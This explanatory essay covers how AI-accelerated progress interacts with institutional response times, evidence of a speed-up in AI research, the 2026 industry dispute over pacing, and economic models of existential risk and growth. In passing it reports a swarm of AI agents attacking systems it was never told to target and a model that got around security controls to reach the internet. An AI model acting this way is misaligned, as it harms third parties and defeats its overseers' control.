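If everything happened ten times as fast, including thought, conversation and elections, history would take the same course in less time. The 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would take 31 hours, but they would still feel like 13 days to Kennedy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the real speed-up would be uneven, because human thinking and learning are hard to speed up and many institutions work to fixed schedules. They call this asymmetric acceleration.

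In an equivalent thought experiment, technology advances exactly as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual waking time to understand just as many inventions and make just as many decisions, so they would be more likely to make a serious mistake.

The two cases differ for dangers that build up over time. Nuclear weapons would exist for about eighty years in the world of sleepers and eight in the compressed century. The longer warning equipment runs, the more false alarms it produces of the kind that sunlight on clouds caused in 1983, so the compressed century should have fewer of them. The figure of more than one close call a year depends on the causes of close calls speeding up too.

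Suppose governments have 20 years' warning of a dangerous technology and need 15 years to prepare for it.

| What speeds up | Warning | Time needed to prepare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 15 years | Ready 5 years early |
| Everything, tenfold | 2 years | 1.5 years | Ready 6 months early |
| Technology only, tenfold | 2 years | 15 years | 13 years late |
| Technology only, twofold | 10 years | 15 years | 5 years late |

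In this example, doubling the speed of technology is enough to leave governments unprepared. With 40 years' warning, the same doubling would still leave them enough time to prepare, so the effect of a speed-up depends on how much spare time governments had to begin with.

Some technologies would also speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where researchers need expensive or slow experiments, as in drug development. This could be dangerous if attacks come from the fast fields and defences from the slow ones. For example, software might quickly get better at designing harmful molecules while antidotes still have to go through clinical trials.

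MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress at this speed would bring distinctive difficulties, and that people should start preparing for them now. They do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual speed.

### How long institutions take to respond

The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945. The following June it proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963, and the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles in 1972. By then the world had about 40,000 warheads. If technology had advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy no faster, the 27 years between the first bombs and the 1972 limits would have contained 270 years of technological progress.

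Much of that delay came from hostility between the two countries, which faster procedures would not have removed. They moved quickly when they wanted an agreement, setting up a direct communication link eight months after the Cuban crisis and signing the test ban two months after that. An institution's response time therefore varies much more than a person's reaction time, because it depends on how badly its members want to act.

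The European Union's AI Act is an example of institutions lagging behind technology without a superpower conflict. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with no rules specifically for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add such rules. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. The legislators did adapt the law to the new technology, but companies released several generations of models before those rules applied.

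In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same complaint about the United States. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a forecast by someone with a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. He also accepts that governments are often right to be slow, because they can do harm by using their grave powers hastily.

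Some of the delay comes from waiting for evidence. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, and only later called for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first good evidence and the harm.

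Slow institutions can also delay benefits. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, which is designed on the assumption that most candidates will not work. He worries that many better drugs arriving at once would overwhelm regulators. In medicine, he is more concerned that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss serious risks, but for AI itself he is more concerned about missed risks.

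### Is adoption slow enough to give people time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reply to fears of a sudden transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. These later stages move at human speed, so rapid progress in laboratories need not cause rapid change outside them. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

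Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as one of their main precedents for slow adoption. American factories got less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and about half by 1920. At first, many owners just replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains in productivity came after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They add that safety rules slow adoption most in fields such as medicine, where mistakes do the most harm.

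This is a good reply to the fear that jobs, schools and courts will all change before anyone can adapt. It is less reassuring about weapons, since a single group of attackers can do great harm even if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt the technology. Developers can also cause accidents before they release a model. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to target. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

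Slow adoption delays defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences than restrict AI models, but the organisations that most need protection are often among the slowest to change. A criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it comes out, while a hospital has to check that a security update will not disable its scanners before installing it.

### Could AI speed up the response as well?

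If AI accelerates research, it might also help governments understand what is happening and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers could help a great deal, and recommend building tools for forecasting, negotiation and decision-making before the fastest progress begins, and removing bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using them. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and some parts of clinical trials.

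Such tools would not speed up the steps that depend on people. Suppose that, in the example above, AI makes four-fifths of the 15-year preparation ten times as fast, while elections, court cases and building trust take as long as ever. The faster part then takes 1.2 years and the rest still takes 3, for a total of 4.2 years. That is far better than 15 but more than twice the two-year warning. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other steps would take a year longer than the warning allows.

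Governments would therefore gain more from shortening the slowest steps than from speeding up the rest. For instance, they could agree in advance on which test results would allow a regulator to act without a new law. Other steps are slow for good reasons. A legislature could let software draft and amend a bill overnight, but the public would have no chance to object to it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some of the hardest decisions will come before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, an agreement to share power after superintelligent AI arrives is feasible only while nobody knows who will hold that power.

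### What emergencies show

Governments can act much faster in a crisis than their ordinary response times suggest. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days later. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief package of about $2.2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency.

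Lending quickly during the pandemic led to losses from fraud. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion of pandemic loans might have been fraudulent, although the agency itself put the figure far lower. A rich country can absorb losses on that scale, but it could not correct a hurried decision about whether to launch missiles.

Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, some procedures kept to their usual schedule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine on 10 December 2020, almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been one reason for the delay. The rule can explain at most part of it, since Pfizer did not apply for authorisation until 20 November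 and the FDA had to check the data.

Emergencies also mobilise people only once the danger is visible. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could damage the ozone layer, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol to limit them until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The discovery seems to have speeded up the agreement a great deal, and there was still time to repair the harm. A society that waits for visible damage will cope well only with technologies whose first disasters are small enough to serve as warnings.

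### How far AI research has accelerated

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on how fast AI labour is growing. In March 2025 they estimated that the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI research effort ever equalled human effort and the trends continued, the two combined would be about 13 times as large a year later.

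More research effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and many experiments take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the growth of training runs to reach limits, such as the electricity supply, within a decade. Their argument therefore needs evidence that AI is speeding up research in practice.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

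The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined index of benchmark tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which human researchers still direct, but thought other factors had contributed much of the acceleration in late 2025.

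The estimate depends on which models the researchers count. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly available models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the case for a lasting acceleration much stronger.

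Employees report far larger effects. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate, most of the saved time would have to be lost to other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish, because the company's overall progress has sped up much less. But people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the mistake is a reason to distrust such surveys. In a review in May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

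*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement over the size of the speed-up is small, but it matters because a company's safety policy can require different precautions on either side of a threshold.

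A doubling at one company is much less than a tenfold increase in progress across all technology. The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it is poor evidence about the pace of medicine, energy or weapons research. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, but its staff changed their minds about this several times as they saw more data. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. One year of data from one company can't support that extrapolation, but it does make the possibility worth preparing for.

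Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. But he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but governments still have to respond to an acceleration without seeing what drives it, which lengthens the delay that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

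### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

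Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states, which he admitted would be much harder.

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him and promised the same access for evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed an industry standards body in July, also backed him. Elon Musk agreed in general but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could hold back new abilities from the public instead. That would help against misuse by customers but do little about accidents inside the companies, or about unreleased models speeding up the next round of research.

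President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. These reactions show why the third step is difficult, since each government may fear the other would use a pause to get ahead.

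Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone. This is a good reason for somebody else to decide when the safeguards are adequate, though it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

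Anthropic did not slow down at once. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that Amodei published his appeal while METR was still gathering the data that showed the company speeding up. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, which they would revise over time,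 on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei seems right that people's choices affect the risk, but this doesn't tell us how much a particular precaution lowers it.

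The new measures are modest. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If each model depended entirely on the one before it, a 14-day wait would stretch a six-week cycle to eight weeks and cut the pace by a quarter. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects are also continuing during the training delay.

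A delay of a few weeks can still give a company time for some safety and security work. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. But legislation takes years, and a treaty with China could take much longer. Amodei says that voluntary measures are not enough and wants federal law to require testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

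## When faster progress lowers the risk

Delay carries risk because nuclear missiles stay on alert and laboratories keep handling dangerous viruses while AI companies wait and legislatures deliberate. Some writers conclude that a world already in danger should move faster. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, make the most careful version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their full model dates from December 2024. In the abstract of a December 2025 revision, they write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

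### Crossing a dangerous range faster

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and the world has to cross a range of technology levels in which that rate is 0.1 per cent a year. At the present speed, the crossing takes 100 years and adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to cumulative risk. At twice the speed, it adds only 0.05, because the world faces the same annual risk for 50 years instead of 100.

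The general version adds up risk over levels of technology instead of over years. If $A$ is the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ the hazard rate at that level and $\dot{A}$ the speed at which technology is advancing, cumulative risk is

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}} \, dA$$

Passing through any level of technology faster reduces the risk that level contributes, because less time is spent there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough, cumulative risk is finite and acceleration lowers it; otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and acceleration cannot make it more likely. In the second case, a permanent acceleration might even make the hazard rate fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, so that catastrophe would no longer be certain.

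To give a sense of scale, they imagine technology leaping ten years ahead overnight. In their simulation the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today and is rising by 2 per cent a year, in step with economic growth. The decade that the leap skips would have added

$$0.001 \int_0^{10} e^{0.02t} \, dt \approx 0.011$$

to cumulative risk. Without the leap, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting survival. Removing 0.011 of cumulative risk multiplies that chance by about 1.011, which raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

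This is a small gain for such a large leap, though even a small change in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. The gain depends on the 0.1 per cent figure, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to match the one the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The calculation treats all of that hazard as state risk. If only a tenth of it comes from the present state of technology and the rest from developing new technology, skipping a decade avoids about a tenth as much state risk.

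People who lived through the leap would have good reason to think it had made the world more dangerous. With the same numbers, the risk of catastrophe over the following 15 years would rise from about 1.7 to 2.1 per cent, because dangerous technologies would arrive sooner. A rough calculation from the simulation's parameters suggests that the leap lowers the total risk up to a given date only if that date is more than about a century away. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed the same thing about an earlier version of the model in 2019, and asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI are thinking about the next 20 to 100. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing down. They address their case for speed to people who care mainly about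 the very long term, who are often the ones asking for caution.

### Why stopping forever is not safe

No society can survive indefinitely at a constant hazard rate above zero, so permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe unless something else lowers the rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear stand-offs and biological dangers again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

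Even growth that never stops can be too slow to make lasting survival possible. In the main model, steady exponential growth is fast enough. But if growth keeps slowing, so that technology advances only as a power of time, the hazard rate falls fast enough only if that power exceeds 5, given the simulation's parameters.

Aschenbrenner had stated the conclusion more bluntly a few years earlier in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "It is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." A forum reply, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that this is probably false if the coming peak of risk is high enough. Suppose stagnation carries a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, while growth means crossing a peak that adds 5 to the cumulative hazard. Growth then gives humanity a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting safety. Stagnation gives it no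 chance of lasting forever but a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, so someone could reasonably prefer it.

The argument also depends on the hazard rate staying the same in a world without new technology. People can make existing technology less dangerous without inventing anything. The United States and Russia, for example, have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, mainly for political reasons. But the hazard rate could also rise. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that society would keep changing even if technology did not, and describes the choice between stasis and progress as a choice between risks.

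A temporary pause differs from permanent stagnation. Ten extra years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would cut the chance of survival by about 1 per cent in relative terms, which is worth accepting if the pause lowers some other risk by more. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by one year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent. Using Ord's figures, he puts the natural risk during that year at 0.0001 per cent. Ord's figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 a century, adds about 0.001 per cent, so waiting is clearly safer on these numbers.

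Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate is about a hundred times higher than Ord's figure for nuclear war. If McAleese's 1 per cent means a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, a year's delay lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would offset the reduction. The two sides could therefore agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about a pause because they disagree about how dangerous the present is. Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would lower the risk, either.

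### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw on environmental economics for a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Some kinds of pollution rise as a poor country industrialises, then fall once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra income. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner suggested that existential risk might follow the same path. Humanity would then be in a time of perils because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that.

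In the 2024 model, the level of technology $A$ sets how much people could consume if they took no precautions. They actually consume a fraction $x$ of that and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for a system to detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. In the simulation, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard rate if people take no further precautions, while halving $x$ cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubled and people spent the whole gain on safety, they would consume as much as before and face half the danger.

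An imaginary planner chooses $x$ to make people as well off as possible, and cares less about the future the further away it is. At first the planner gives up no consumption, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. The simulation starts in about 1949, and the planner begins to make sacrifices about a century later. The hazard rate peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent a year. In the long run it falls by about 0.4 per cent of its value each year, which halves it about every 170 years, so the time of perils lasts for centuries.

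In this model, faster growth brings the richer and more careful period forward. It also makes the planner more careful now, because the future looks better. But survival is possible only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough, which economists measure with a number, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and the hazard rate falls too slowly for humanity to survive. When it is higher, each doubling is worth less than the last, and survival becomes possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in the middle of the usual estimates. Aschenbrenner warned in his 2019 draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

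The direct evidence for such a curve is thin. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Three hundred years ago it spent nothing, since almost nobody had thought of existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the real figure is much higher, because regulations also cost money and many precautions against smaller disasters help against large ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says that models in which societies come to put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

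The evidence from pollution is mixed. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs, fell by more than 90 per cent between 1970 and 2020, but world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were still setting records in 2024. A country gets most of the benefit of cutting its own sulphur dioxide, but shares the benefit of cutting its carbon dioxide with everyone. Reducing existential risk is much more like cutting carbon dioxide in this respect.

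### Thorstad's objections and the reply

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but does not find it convincing. Harris (2023) sets out his doubts in *Summary*. Aschenbrenner's early model assumed that consumption drives the danger, as it does with climate change, but the worst dangers probably come from new technology. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much they consume. Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety would always reduce the risk. Stockpiling food helps a little against an asteroid, but real protection would require a way to deflect one, and people could use that technology to send asteroids towards the Earth. Finally, real societies may not do what an ideal planner would.

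In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to his criticism. They are right about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. Their reply is weaker on whether money can buy safety, which their model assumes by making $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. They defend this assumption by pointing out that without it, a catastrophe is unavoidable at any speed of progress unless consumption falls to nothing. That explains why the model needs the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

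They largely concede that real policy may be bad. Their conclusion requires policy to be optimal or at least moving in that direction, and they cite a 2024 paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current spending on existential risk is far too low even for people who care mostly about the present. If the model's world were divided into 25 equal countries, each would bear the full cost of its own precautions but receive only a twenty-fifth of the benefit. With the simulation's parameters, these countries would begin to make sacrifices more than a century later than a single planner would. By then the hazard rate would be more than eight times the highest level the planner would have allowed. Fear of rivals could delay them further, since rich countries have often spent their wealth on weapons.

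Even under bad policy, acceleration still reduces the total risk if the 25 countries eventually respond to their growing wealth. However late that response is, they will make it sooner if they get rich sooner. The argument fails when the response depends on the date instead of on wealth or technology.

### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this. The hazard rate is $A_t x_t$, where technology $A_t$ makes the world more dangerous and $x_t$ represents policies and tools that make it safer. $x_t$ shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$, regardless of how technology changes. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, cumulative risk is $1/(1-k)$ if $k < 1$ and infinite otherwise.

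With $k$ at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. At 0.9, cumulative risk is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000. At 1 or above, the chance is zero, even though safety measures keep improving forever. The units are arbitrary, so these figures are not forecasts.

Only a permanent acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. If technology suddenly became and stayed twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, cumulative risk in the first case would double from 2 to 4, and the chance of survival would fall to about 2 per cent. This is the formal version of the worry about asymmetric acceleration. Disease surveillance and computer security are more likely than treaties or elections to speed up along with technology, so the real world probably lies somewhere between the two models.

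### When speed itself is the danger

Transition risk weakens the case for speed in another way. If introducing each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a trigger pull in Russian roulette, introducing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk. Stopping altogether would be safest, because it would avoid the risk of introducing any more technologies.

Faster progress increases risk if doing several dangerous things at once is riskier than doing them one after another. Two new technologies might interact in ways nobody has tested, or a regulator who can properly supervise one risky experiment might miss something when supervising two. Suppose doubling the speed of development quadruples the yearly transition risk. The same developments then take half as long, so their total risk doubles.

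Good policy can soften this effect. A system that monitors wastewater for new viruses protects against ten risky experiments just as well as against one, so a burst of experiments may persuade a government to pay for it. In the 2024 model, this can make acceleration safer even when running experiments at the same time is more dangerous. But the model assumes that all precautions protect against many experiments as well as they do against one, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unrealistic, since ten laboratories need ten sets of safety equipment. They treat the effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

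### A combined illustration

In the real world people face both kinds of risk. The following illustration combines them, using invented numbers. Let $v$ be the speed of progress through some range of technology, with the present speed equal to 1. Let $S$ be the state risk and $T$ the transition risk of the whole crossing at that speed. State risk lasts for a time proportional to $1/v$. The yearly transition risk rises as $v^z$, but it too lasts for a time proportional to $1/v$, so the total is

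$$X = \frac{S}{v} + T v^{z-1}$$

The number $z$ measures how steeply transition risk rises with speed. If $z$ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly transition risk, and total risk is lowest when $v = \sqrt{S/T}$. The table shows what happens if existing weapons add to one kind of risk or to both.

| Case | $S$ | $T$ | Total risk at present speed | Safest speed | Total risk at safest speed |
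|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weapons | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Weapons add state risk | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Weapons add transition risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Weapons add both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The weapons make the world more dangerous in every case, but whether they are a reason for faster or slower progress depends on the kind of danger they add. They are a reason to go faster if they mainly add a danger that builds up year after year, such as false alarms, and if better technology would end it. If they mainly make change itself more dangerous, for instance because a sudden shift of power might provoke a nuclear war, slower progress is safer. People who say that existing weapons make rapid change especially dangerous are therefore making a claim about $T$. Evidence that the weapons are dangerous in any ordinary year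 is evidence for a high $S$, which by itself is a reason to hurry.

However, the formula overstates how much speed reduces risk, because it assumes that all the state risk ends when the world has crossed the range. Better software or medicine would not lead countries to dismantle their missiles. Suppose half of the 0.10 in the first row comes from dangers that only politics can end, and that politics takes the same number of years however fast technology advances. Faster progress would then not reduce that half, and the safest speed would fall from 1.4 to 1.

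The result also depends heavily on $z$. If $z$ is 1, faster progress is always safer, although the transition risk remains. If $z$ is 3, the safest speed in the first row is 1. Nobody knows the real value of $z$, and it may differ between technologies. With $z$ at 2, the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee would raise the total risk in the first row from 0.15 to 0.51.

The 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* seems to reach a similar general result. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the risk-minimising growth rate can be finite when transition risk rises steeply enough, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The newsletter also claims that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The quoted passage does not support that claim, because the safest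 speed can be above zero and still well below the present one, as in the third row of the table.

### Changing the order of inventions

In the first row of the table, moving from the present speed to the safest one lowers the total risk only from 0.15 to 0.14. Halving the state risk at the present speed would lower it to 0.10.

Bostrom's proposal of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and bring protective ones forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose main results apply only if all technologies speed up together, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation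 arriving sooner.

Some technologies are easy to identify as protective. Better masks and cleaner indoor air would help against both natural and engineered viruses, and it is hard to see how anyone could use them as weapons. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished such defences from technologies that make a dangerous technology safer to use and from those that replace it. Other technologies, such as asteroid deflection, are harder to identify as protective.

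Von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep dangerous knowledge apart from useful knowledge for more than about five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* replies that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. It adds that governments could do this without slowing science down, by putting money and effort into safety that they would otherwise have spent on speeding science up. This seems the least controversial conclusion in the dispute, but it doesn't settle what to do about a technology such as general-purpose AI, which can strengthen both attack and defence.

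### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones assumed that progress brings risk and asked when the benefits justify that risk. In a 2016 paper, he treated technological development as a game of Russian roulette. *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone in any year that people use it.

In one of his examples, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years and then stop. If people survived, they would by then be about 55 times as rich, but they would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four or five years, having taken a risk of about 4 per cent. They stop sooner because people with a high $\gamma$ soon have most of what money can give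 them and so have little reason to risk extinction for more.

*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, notes an important exception that Jones finds. People might accept much more risk if AI also helped them live longer. Extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, but avoiding death from cancer is worth as much to them as avoiding death from AI.

In Jones's models, the total risk depends on how far society goes before it stops, not on how quickly it gets there. The models also assume that stopping is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe in their 2025 abstract as the main gap in this kind of work. If other dangers continue after society stops using AI, and more advanced AI could reduce them, it may be worth going further than Jones's figures suggest.

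### Ord on advancing progress

The quality of future lives matters as well as survival. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks whether it would be good to bring all future progress forward by a year. The usual argument for doing so is that every later generation would be a little better off. Ord replies that whether this is good depends on how humanity ends, and in particular on whether faster progress also makes that end come sooner.

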